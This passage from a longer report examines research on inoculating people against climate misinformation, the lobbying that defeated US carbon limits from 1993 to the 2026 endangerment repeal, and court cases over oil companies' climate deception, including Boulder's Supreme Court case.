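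*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested whether a warning about the tobacco industry's tactics could protect people from misleading climate coverage. Reading a news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space lowered American participants' average estimate of scientific agreement from 69% to 64%. People who had first read how tobacco companies staged a false debate gave 70%, so the warning cancelled the article's effect. People who had first read about the 97% scientific consensus gave 86%. That message still worked despite the article, probably because the article only implied disagreement, whereas the petition asserts it.

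More recent experiments are larger, and their results are less encouraging. The effect size d in the table is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) included 10,527 people, about a third of whom saw the 97% message. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a warning and the petition, and measured how long the protection lasted.

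| Experiment | What it measured | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| 27-country test, consensus message | Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| | Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 |
| | Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| | Support for public action | 0.02 |
| Maertens and colleagues, warning before the petition | Estimate of agreement, same day | 0.74 |
| | Estimate of agreement, after 8 days | 0.38 |
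| | Estimate of agreement, after 29 days | 0.28 |
| | After 29 days, with a reminder at 8 days | 0.48 |

An effect of 0.47 means that a person who has read the message will give a higher estimate than one who hasn't about 63 times in 100. For support for public action, the figure is 51, where 50 would mean no effect. Two earlier reviews that pooled many experiments found much the same, so the result is fairly secure for a single short message. The participants came from social media and more than two thirds had a degree, which may have left less room for the message to change their minds.

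The warnings fade mainly because people forget them. Maertens and colleagues found that people's memory of the warning was a better predictor of their resistance than their motivation was, and that a reminder improved memory but not motivation. It is uncertain whether adding the reminder worked better than a single warning, since the difference was not statistically significant.

An advance message that protects people against one piece of disinformation may not protect them against many. When people in 12 countries read 20 real pieces of climate disinformation in a row, which is closer to what a long campaign does, six kinds of advance message gave them almost no protection, though most of the six did help against the first piece. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) also cites several recent studies that question how well advance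 warnings protect people.

### Where the models simplify

Real audiences discount evidence from sources with a stake in the outcome, possibly very heavily, but the audiences in both models don't. Suppose the observer with the five misleading studies learns that 30 teams ran the experiment and that somebody sent her every result in the product's favour. If the product were safe, about 19 of the 30 studies would have favoured it. Five is so few that the count alone makes the odds about a million to 1 that the product is harmful, so the five studies should now alarm her instead of reassuring her.

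To reason like this, she has to know how many studies there were and that somebody chose among them, and campaigns usually hide both. Front groups are set up to conceal who is choosing. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the petition's source before showing it, so their participants couldn't discount it either. Bodies such as the IPCC show how many studies there are, because they review them all together. That may be one reason critics linked to the Global Climate Coalition attacked an IPCC chapter author instead of producing a rival body of research.

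*Merchants of Doubt*, an economics paper that shares its title with the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book on the tobacco strategy, models a policymaker who weighs the credibility of sources. In the model, a company can still create doubt by suggesting that the environmental group opposing it may be extremist, or by setting up a think tank to testify. The company does better if the think tank sometimes takes extreme positions that nobody should believe. Presumably, if the think tank spoke up only when the company had a good case, its silence would reveal that the company had a bad one.

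Political identity is harder to fit into either model. Under Bayes' rule, everyone who trusts the same evidence shifts their beliefs in the same direction, but when Cook and colleagues showed people the petition, supporters of free markets became less accepting of human-caused warming and opponents became more accepting. Warning people about fake experts beforehand removed this split. Weatherall and colleagues note that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can divide a community into lasting camps. The 27-country test is more encouraging, because people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, having started further from the truth.

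The largest gap is between belief and policy. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, the government changes the law as soon as citizens change their minds. In the experiments, people revised their view of what scientists think but hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. *Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) confirmed by experiment that industry-sponsored messages make people less certain about the harms of fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks. This is direct evidence that the campaigns affect opinion, but not of how far opinion then changes the law. Companies that lobby legislators directly don't need to change public opinion first.

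## Lobbying against carbon limits, from Kyoto to 2026

Congress has considered taxes and caps on carbon dioxide since 1993 and has never passed one into law. Opponents did much of their work openly, through registered lobbyists, local advertising and commissioned studies of what the limits would cost. The effect of these efforts is hard to judge because each proposal also had its own weaknesses, but two economists have estimated it for one bill.

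### Why a few producers can outweigh everybody else

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group with little at stake per person. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $300 million a year each and spare 300 million people $20 of damage each. In total, it would cost $3 billion and prevent $6 billion of harm. A company that could lower the rule's chances by one percentage point would save $3 million a year on average, which pays for several lobbyists. A citizen who somehow raised the chances by one point would gain 20 cents on average.

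The citizen would get her $20 even if other people did the work, so she has little reason to join in. Each company would also prefer to leave the lobbying to the other nine. But in a group of ten, everyone can see who hasn't paid, and one company's stake may be large enough for it to lobby alone.

Carbon dioxide is an extreme case, because most of the benefit of an American limit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who can't vote in American elections. Olson's argument applies to the winners from a carbon limit as well as to polluters, though. Gas producers who take customers from coal, for example, have a lot at stake and should organise too. The argument also doesn't explain why millions of people pay dues to environmental groups.

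### The energy tax of 1993

In February 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (Btu), mainly to reduce the budget deficit and partly to cut pollution. His officials had ruled out a tax on carbon because they needed the cooperation of Robert Byrd, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, according to *The Btu Tax Experience* (Erlandson, 1994). The rates were 25.7 cents per million Btu for coal, gas and nuclear power and 59.9 cents for oil products, and the government expected to raise about $71 billion, according to *Assessing the impact of a BTU tax on the US economy*. The oil rate came to about 7.5 cents on a gallon of petrol. Coal would have paid the same rate as gas, although it releases 1.8 times as much carbon for the same heat.

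The government soon began granting exemptions. It agreed to exempt ethanol, a concession it could have avoided, since the Senate then rejected two amendments that would have done the same. It went on to exempt farmers' diesel and home heating oil. Each exemption encouraged other industries to ask for one.

In April the National Association of Manufacturers, the API and other businesses formed the American Energy Alliance solely to defeat the tax. It paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller more than $1 million to put nearly 45 people to work in 23 states, according to TIME's *I Hear You, I Hear You*. They drafted editorials for small weekly newspapers, helped school boards calculate their energy tax bills, and commissioned local economists to estimate job losses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy Plan Unravels As Lobbyists Pick It Apart* reported that in some states the alliance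 paid for polls and sent the results to lawmakers. A Burson-Marsteller executive told TIME that a decade earlier 10 to 15 lobbyists in Washington could have killed the tax, but lawmakers now had to hear the noise "echoed from the folks back home".

Democrats held 11 of the 20 seats on the Senate Finance Committee, so the campaign could stop the tax with a tie if one of them defected. David Boren of Oklahoma came out against it on May 19, the day before rallies in his state. Later that month the House passed the budget with the tax in it by 219 votes to 213, but the Senate committee replaced the tax with a gasoline tax of 4.3 cents a gallon.

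The API had pledged nearly $5 million to fight the tax. With the fee to Burson-Marsteller, the known spending comes to about $6 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what the tax would have raised. This does not show that the spending defeated the tax. Boren represented an oil state and might have opposed it anyway, and Clinton had campaigned on a tax cut for the middle class. Erlandson, who worked for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that wanted the tax, thought the exemptions had ruined it and that it would have failed on its own.

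Most companies that stood to gain from Clinton's proposed energy tax stayed out of the debate, including firms that sold energy-saving equipment. The oil companies Arco and Unocal backed the plan at first. Citicorp might have preferred an energy tax to a higher corporate tax, but it opposed the plan because it would hurt many of the bank's clients.

### Kyoto

Byrd also helped lead the next fight. On July 25, 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, for a resolution by Byrd and the Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). In the resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set new limits for rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries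 in the same period.

Hagel's evidence of harm came partly from the oil industry. The API had hired economists led by David Montgomery at the consulting firm Charles River Associates to estimate what a treaty would cost. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) found that Hagel quoted their figures to the Senate without mentioning who had paid for them. Mobil did the same in its newspaper columns. The economists estimated that a treaty would require a carbon price of $200 to $580 a ton, which Mobil translated into an extra 50 cents to $1.50 on a gallon of petrol.

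Their method made high cost estimates almost inevitable. They assumed that the economy was already running as well as it could, so any limit on emissions would hurt it, and that it would cut emissions mostly by using less energy. They also assumed that a clean source of energy would take over once the carbon price rose high enough, but that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in the optimistic case. Solar and wind power now undercut new coal and gas plants in much of the world. Paul Bernstein, one of the team, has since criticised the studies for leaving out the cost of doing nothing. He told Franta that he thought the API knew the models would show a cost. He still considers the cost estimates sound as far as they went, but thinks people should have used them to compare climate policies, not to argue against having any.

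A consultants' report alone does not explain the Senate's 95 to 0 vote. Senators who wanted action on climate change also voted for the resolution, and its objection to exempting developing countries from limits had substance. In the resolution, the Senate predicted that those countries' emissions might overtake those of the United States and other rich countries by 2015, and this happened several years sooner. Limits on American factories alone might have moved some production and its emissions abroad. But rich countries had produced most past carbon emissions, and in 1992 they had agreed to take the lead in combating climate change.

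Clinton's government signed the Kyoto treaty in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, so the Senate never voted on ratification, although people often say that it rejected the treaty. Some companies wanted it. John Palmisano, a lobbyist for the energy trader Enron, wrote in December 1997 that it would be good for the company's share price. The memo appears on a free-market blog in Bradley (2025), in *THIS AGREEMENT WILL BE GOOD FOR ENRON STOCK!!*

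President George W. Bush repeated both of the resolution's objections in a March 2001 letter to four senators (The White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). He also opposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, mainly because a government study had found that they would shift power generation from coal to gas and raise electricity prices. He added that scientific knowledge of global warming was incomplete and that carbon dioxide was not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act. That June, officials prepared to ask the Global Climate Coalition which international alternatives to Kyoto it would support, according to Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*. Governments ordinarily ask industries what rules they would accept, but this government had already dropped the treaty that the industry opposed.

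### The Waxman–Markey bill

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions, issues permits equal to that limit, and lets companies buy and sell them, so that the cuts happen where they are cheapest. The Senate rejected one such bill by 55 to 43 in 2003 and another by 60 to 38 in 2005, and a third failed in 2008. Opponents quoted Charles River Associates each time.

Of the bills to limit carbon, one by two Democratic representatives, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, came closest to becoming law. It would have cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House passed it in the summer of 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009–10, according to *Political lobbying and climate policy* (Meng). No other policy attracted as much lobbying spending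 between 2000 and 2016, according to *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019).

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of that money. Lobbying records show how much a company spent but often not which result it wanted, and companies' own statements may be unreliable, so Meng and Rode inferred each company's interests from market prices. Traders in a prediction market could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the price of the bet reflected how likely they thought it was. If that price rose by 10 points and a company's shares fell by 0.3%, after allowing for the movement of the whole stock market, then a change from no chance of passage to certain passage would cost the company about 3% of its value. Repeating the comparison over many days gives an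 estimate of each company's gain or loss.

By this measure, General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric stood to gain, and both were among the highest spenders. Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford stood to lose. The more a company expected to gain or lose, the more it spent, as Olson's argument predicts. Expected winners also spent more in total than expected losers, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from Rode's institute, EPIC.

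But the losers' lobbying had more effect. Meng and Rode fitted a game-theoretic model to the data, in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend and the spending changes the bill's chances. They calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% (Fernandez 2019, *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*). Earlier research had estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage, in 2018 dollars. Multiplying that by 13% gives an expected cost to society of about $60 billion.

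The 13-point figure is less certain than the $700 million. The 55% is a model estimate, and the prediction market may have had few traders. A company that expected to lose money from the bill might also have lobbied for free permits rather than for the bill's defeat. The $467 billion is also uncertain because it is a forecast. American emissions fell to about the bill's 2020 target without it, helped by cheap natural gas, renewable energy and the pandemic, so most of the benefit would have come from later cuts.

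Meng and Rode could not establish why the losers lobbied more effectively. They suggested that the losers might have been better at organising, at working out the bill's consequences, or at lobbying on related issues. Senate rules probably helped too, because 41 senators can block a bill that needs 60 votes to proceed, so opponents had fewer people to persuade.

As a remedy, they also proposed giving more of the free permits to the companies that would otherwise oppose the bill. Those companies would have less reason to fight it, but the government would have less revenue to return to households, and voters might see the permits as a reward for obstruction.

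### Other reasons the bill failed

Meng and Rode estimate that the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. Lobbying therefore accounts for 13 of those 58 percentage points, and other factors account for the rest.

The recession may have helped defeat the cap-and-trade bill. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and opponents warned of higher prices, calling the bill "cap-and-tax". To ease fears of foreign competition, the bill would have given free permits to energy-intensive industries that compete with imports. President Obama put health care first, and Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat after Ted Kennedy died. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) makes the broader point that most bills fail in the American system, so failure needs less explaining than success.

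The political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the bill's supporters, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). She argued that its main backer, the United States Climate Action Partnership, concentrated on making deals in Congress instead of energising its supporters. This coalition of businesses and environmental groups expected its business members to bring Republican votes, but they didn't. BP and ConocoPhillips left it in February 2010. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, had confronted legislators at public meetings throughout the summer of 2009, and Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* describes the environmentalists as taking a rest.

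These explanations partly overlap with lobbying. Voters feared higher prices partly because politicians quoted high estimates. Representative Virginia Foxx told the House that the bill would destroy more than two million jobs, citing "the independent Charles River Associates". The gap between Democrats and Republicans over the threat of climate change also doubled between 2001 and 2010, after years of industry-funded doubt, though other issues were dividing the parties as well. Meng and Rode's 13-point estimate covers only companies' recorded lobbying on this bill, not any effect of the earlier campaigns. Still, the bill would probably have had trouble in the Senate in 2010 even if no company had opposed it.

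### The repeal of 2026

With no prospect of a law, Obama's government turned to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, contrary to Bush's letter. In 2009 the EPA formally found that six of them endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles and other sources. But a later government can repeal an agency's rules without passing a law, and Meng noted that Trump's first administration found it easier to dismantle Obama's limits on power plants because Congress had never legislated for them.

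Trump's second administration went further. On February 12, 2026, the EPA announced that it was repealing the endangerment finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, including those for past model years, as DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains. The repeal took effect on April 20. It will probably lead to similar changes for power plants and the oil and gas industry, according to National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026). In *What They Are Saying* (2026), the EPA claims that the repeal will save Americans $1.3 trillion.

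The EPA relied on legal arguments in the final rule, as Guillén and Chemnick (2026) reported in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, and did not attack climate science. One of its justifications is that limits on vehicles would be "futile". Almost every individual source of carbon dioxide is small compared with the world total, so the same reasoning would excuse nearly all of them.

Companies had conflicting interests in the repeal. Groups representing smaller oil and gas producers supported it, according to MNI's *EPA Emissions Repeal Highlights* (2026). So did the American Energy Alliance, which has the same name as the 1993 coalition. In *Historic Victory*, it argued that a decision to widen the Clean Air Act rests "with Congress and Congress alone", where opponents of carbon limits had won every time.

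Manufacturers that had invested since 2009 to meet the limits now face uncertainty, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes, and makers of electric vehicles and alternative fuels may lose customers. Federal regulation can also protect companies by overriding stricter state rules. The EPA maintains that states still may not regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, even though it no longer does so itself. In *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects the courts to have to settle the question. A large company might therefore reasonably prefer a mild federal limit to none.

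Opponents of the repeal challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on February 18, and dozens more joined them within weeks. In June environmental and health groups sued over the way the agency had made the decision (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On July 29 about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the main case for 30 days. They argued that the agency had replaced its original analysis of futility, which relied on a report by climate sceptics, with a new one that the public had never seen (motion quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments (Watts Up With That?, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*).

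Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that the court is moving slowly so that a new Democratic president could reverse the policy in 2029. He thinks the challengers' motions are probably meant to buy a few months. Delay hurts the challengers, though, because the repeal remains in force unless the court suspends it. The EPA's own plans have also slowed, and its next major climate rollback may be waiting for a Supreme Court case, according to Chemnick (2026) in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*. In a separate case, D.C. Circuit judges seemed to doubt that the agency had acted properly when it gave oil and gas companies more time to cut methane, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

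## What the courts have made of the industry's knowledge

No American court has yet decided whether an oil company deceived the public about climate science. Two trials give the best idea of what a plaintiff would have to prove. Cigarette companies lost the first, and ExxonMobil won the second, which was about its carbon accounting. The Supreme Court is now considering whether cities and states may bring climate cases.

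### From knowledge to wrongdoing

In a traditional fraud case, the plaintiff must prove that a company knew the truth, that it made a misleading statement about something important, that the plaintiff relied on the statement, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result. The plant owner who worked out that the smoke did 15 of damage a year, and told nobody, meets only the first condition. Printing a leaflet that called the smoke harmless would meet the second. A family who bought the house next door because of the leaflet, and suffered a loss as a result, could meet the other two. A neighbour who had always lived there and never saw the leaflet breathes the same smoke but has no claim for fraud. That neighbour could still sue for nuisance, because a nuisance claim depends on the smoke rather than on what anybody said about it.

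Legislatures have relaxed these conditions for some kinds of cases, so the same internal memo can be decisive in one court and almost irrelevant in another.

| To be proved | Traditional fraud | Federal racketeering law, as used on tobacco | New York securities law | Colorado consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, or recklessness |
| Important misleading statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
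| Reliance | Yes | No | No | Only as a way of showing that the deception caused the loss |
| Damage | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Why the tobacco companies lost

In 1999 the US Justice Department sued the big cigarette makers under a 1970 racketeering law that Congress had written with organised crime in mind. The department had to show that the companies had acted together and committed a series of frauds by mail or broadcast. After a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages.

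Kessler used the companies' own papers to compare what they said privately and publicly on the same subject. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive and six others swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The companies also knew that smokers of "light" cigarettes inhale more deeply or smoke more to get the same nicotine, so they take in about as much tar as before. They kept selling these brands to people worried about their health.

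The companies appealed, partly on the ground that a corporation does not intend a fraud merely because one employee knows a fact and another denies it. The D.C. Circuit upheld Kessler's main findings in 2009. The evidence showed that the executives responsible for the statements knew they were false, so the court did not need to rule on whether the knowledge of different employees can be combined to prove intent. This is why it matters that Black spoke to Exxon's management committee and Levine to its board. For the same reason, Joselow's uncertainty about who at Ford read Plass's work would be a serious gap in a lawsuit.

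Racketeering law also let Kessler judge the tobacco companies as a group, because they had run their campaign jointly through bodies such as the Tobacco Institute. In the climate record, Exxon made most of the early forecasts and Mobil published most of the early newspaper columns. A plaintiff who proved a conspiracy would not have to match every column with a memo from the same company.

The government's victory cost the companies little. It had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that this law allows only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler banned words such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The first ones appeared in November 2017, after years of argument over the wording.

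### New York against ExxonMobil

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in November 2015, soon after journalists published the early internal papers. Three years later, after gathering millions of pages of documents, the office sued over a much narrower issue, the cost of carbon that the company used in its planning.

ExxonMobil had told investors that it prepared for future climate policy by assuming a "proxy cost" on carbon dioxide of up to $60 a ton in rich countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. The attorney general alleged that the company's planners often used less. For some years their guidance for 2030 was $40, which would lower the projected cost of a project emitting a million tons a year by $20 million a year. For oil sands projects in Alberta, they sometimes assumed only the charges already in the law. Investors would therefore have thought the company better protected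 against regulation than it was.

ExxonMobil answered that the two numbers had different purposes. The proxy cost stood for all the policies that might discourage people from using oil and gas, and the company used it to forecast demand. The lower figure was what a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions. The two need not be equal, because a tax on motorists, for instance, would reduce demand for oil without charging the oil field anything.

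Justice Barry Ostrager, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for ExxonMobil in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved any important misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, and noted that it had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. The state had dropped its two claims of ordinary fraud at the end of the trial. The claims it lost were easier to prove, because the law did not require it to show intent or reliance.

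Ostrager also wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that nothing in his opinion absolved ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. He did not need to decide what Exxon's scientists knew in 1982 or whether the columns in *The New York Times* were honest. In reply to the study that measured the accuracy of its temperature forecasts, ExxonMobil has quoted his praise for its "culture of disciplined analysis, planning, accounting, and reporting", but he was describing the employees who had testified about carbon costs.

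### ExxonMobil's defence

ExxonMobil's case is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. Its scientists published their climate research in journals for decades and helped write IPCC reports, which weakens the claim that the company kept its knowledge secret. Governments had the same science and did little with it. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told a House committee in October 2021 that the company's public statements had been consistent with what scientists generally thought at the time. That is largely right for the 1980s, when Exxon's managers and outside scientists had much the same doubts about the size and timing of the warming.

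The company also argues that activists built the slogan "Exxon knew" by choosing a few lines from an enormous record. New York's investigation gives this some weight. The attorney general's office investigated what Exxon had known, read millions of pages, and then sued the company over something else. One possible reason is that the record was innocent. Another is that New York's securities law protects investors, and most of them had not relied on a 1997 column when they bought their shares. Not every attorney general gave up on the broader claim, since Massachusetts sued in 2019 over what the company had told consumers as well as investors.

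American law strongly protects political arguments such as Mobil's columns on the Kyoto treaty. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a case in which railroads had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers, through groups that appeared to be independent. The Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this, however unethical it was, so front groups are not illegal in themselves. But in the tobacco appeal the D.C. Circuit held that neither this doctrine nor the right to free speech protects deliberate fraud. Free speech therefore protects ExxonMobil when it calls a treaty too expensive, but its defense is weaker for the statement that nobody knew what role man-made gases might play.

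In a case against an oil company, reliance on its false statements may be the hardest thing to prove. A smoker who believed the tobacco companies might otherwise have quit and lived longer. But a driver who understood the effects of carbon dioxide might still have driven to work, and giving up the car would not have noticeably reduced the warming that driver experienced. In January 2025 a New York judge dismissed New York City's suit over oil companies' recent advertising, partly because the city had said both that consumers cared about climate change and that they did not know fossil fuels caused it. Any harm from the campaigns probably came mainly from delaying laws, which is harder to trace to a particular statement.

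ExxonMobil's defence is weakest for the years after 2000, when the company still called the science unsettled in its columns, although its own scientists did not do so in their papers. No court has tested this part of the record at trial.

### Boulder's claim

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor on April 17, 2018. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly changed the climate by producing and selling fossil fuels while concealing the dangers, and should share the cost of dealing with heat, drought, floods and wildfires. According to Legal Planet, the plaintiffs claim nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and violation of Colorado's consumer protection law. The suit predates the Marshall Fire of December 2021, which killed two people, destroyed nearly 1,100 homes and did an estimated $2 billion of damage, according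 to the Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026).

How much the companies would owe depends on what they did wrong. Suppose climate change had added $100 million to the county's costs and one company's fuels had caused 2% of the warming. If selling the fuel was wrongful, the company's share is $2 million. If only the deception was wrongful, and a tenth of that fuel would not have been sold without it, the share is $200,000. But if a joint campaign delayed laws that would have prevented a tenth of all the warming, the companies together caused $10 million of the costs. To prove the $10 million, Boulder would have to show that those laws would otherwise have passed, but the Senate had other reasons for rejecting limits.

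A Colorado court accepted that Boulder was seeking "damages from upstream producers", as the Climate Litigation Database quotes it, rather than asking a polluter to stop polluting. In May 2025 the state's supreme court ruled 5 to 2 that the case could go ahead. The US Supreme Court had refused a nearly identical petition over Honolulu's lawsuit in January 2025, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *The Supreme Court will hear a climate deception case against Big Oil*, but in February 2026 it agreed to hear the Boulder case.

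### Does federal law bar the suit?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which Bomboy (2026) quotes in *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*. The Clean Air Act expressly preempts state emission standards for vehicles, but it has no clause barring suits for damages, so ExxonMobil and Suncor argue that the bar is implied. They argue first that Congress gave federal authorities control of air pollution, and that dozens of states awarding billions of dollars would in effect be setting energy policy. Their second, broader argument is that the structure of the Constitution leaves cross-border pollution to federal law.

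Past rulings help both sides. Landowners in Vermont sued a paper mill in New York over pollution in the lake between them, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that they could not use Vermont's law but could use New York's. The companies rely on the first half of that ruling and Boulder's supporters on the second. The rule would be almost unworkable for carbon dioxide, which comes from every state and country. In 2011 the court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced suits over greenhouse gases under judge-made federal law, but it expressly left open whether such suits could be brought under state law.

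Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues for Boulder in Legal Planet's guide to the case. He points to a 1984 ruling in which the court allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, although federal law controlled nuclear safety almost entirely. The companies' briefs do not mention this ruling. Camacho also contends that no federal statute has ever preempted a state claim of deception, but this is too broad, because in 1992 the court stopped states from using their consumer laws against misleading airline fare advertisements. However, the federal airline law explicitly overrides state rules, and the Clean Air Act has no similar clause for advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog with little sympathy for sweeping liability, also finds no legal basis for the Clean Air Act argument, though it sees serious questions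 about how far the defendants' conduct reaches.

### The argument of October 5, 2026

Eight justices heard the case because Samuel Alito, who owns oil company shares, withdrew without giving a reason. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the earlier suits over tobacco and opioids and asked the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam: "If this is chapter three, were chapters one and two also preempted?" Shanmugam replied that this case was a different book, because the earlier suits had identified the harm more specifically and did not involve air or water pollution.

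Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, insisted that the case was about deception, not emissions. Kagan seemed unsure, since the injury comes from the emissions. She suggested that Boulder's theory depended on holding the companies responsible for too much carbon dioxide, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited rulings that treat pollution across state lines as a federal matter.

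Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the position of the Trump administration, which argued on the companies' side. In its 2026 decisions, the EPA had said it had no authority over greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Gorsuch wondered whether "nobody can sue at all" if the act also barred state suits. The administration's lawyer, Sarah Harris, answered that Congress had dealt with the matter through its rules on renewable fuel. This reply is weak because the court's 2011 ruling rested on Congress having given the EPA the power to decide whether and how to regulate these gases, and the EPA now denies having that power.

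Chief Justice John Roberts pressed both sides. He told the companies that people can ordinarily sue over injuries caused from another state, such as being hit by a rock thrown across the border. But he told Russell that if Boulder won, a municipality in every state would presumably file a copy of its complaint the next day. Kavanaugh worried that such suits could bankrupt the companies. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Supreme Court justices question Big Oil’s bid to escape climate deception lawsuits* (2026) replies that tobacco and opioid makers still sell their products. Cigarette makers do, but several opioid makers, including Purdue Pharma, went bankrupt.

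Reporters had different impressions. Roll Call thought that a majority was sceptical of Boulder. Sanders (2026), in *The Supreme Court justices weren’t buying some of Big Oil’s arguments*, stressed the doubts about the companies. The news site that published the article links prominently to the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the lawsuits. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* helps reconcile these accounts. It reported that the justices were reluctant to accept the constitutional argument but also doubted that the suits could be sustained. Camacho told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day", but they can still win on the Clean Air Act.

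The justices might also avoid the question. They had asked both sides whether the court has the power to hear the case before Colorado's courts have finished with it, and Clarence Thomas, a conservative, and Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal, both raised the point. The table lists the five possible results that Camacho sets out, plus a tie.

| Ruling | Effect on Boulder's suit | Effect on similar suits |
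|---|---|---|
| No power to hear the case yet | Goes on in Colorado | They go on |
| Federal law bars all such claims | Ends | Several dozen probably end |
| Colorado may not apply its law to emitters elsewhere | Deception claims survive | Plaintiffs can refocus on deception |
| No federal bar | Returns to Colorado for discovery | They go on |
| Only one of the companies' arguments decided | Depends on which | Uncertain |
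| 4 to 4 tie | Goes on in Colorado | No national precedent |

A tie leaves the Colorado ruling standing, so the companies need five of the eight votes and Boulder needs four. Another law professor told Drugmand that Kagan, Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor were not persuaded by the constitutional argument. If all three also reject the Clean Air Act argument, the companies would need the votes of all five other justices. The court had not ruled by early December 2026 but will probably do so before its term ends in June 2027.

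### Bills to shield the companies

Congress could settle the matter without the court. In September 2026, about three weeks before the argument, Republicans introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits, according to Inside Climate News, which also published Kusnetz (2026), *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. If a new law explicitly barred the lawsuits, the companies would not need the court to find an implied bar in existing law, though their opponents could still challenge the new law in court. Any bill not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

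The 2005 law that protects gun makers from suits over crimes committed with their products is a precedent. It makes an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, and plaintiffs have used that exception to get some cases into court. So the wording on deception would matter most. Boulder would keep its consumer protection claim under a shield against claims for emissions alone, but not under a shield against any claim connected with climate change.

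Such a law could also cancel companies' liability for statements they had already made, whereas the campaigns against carbon limits prevented future costs.

### What a losing plaintiff can still win

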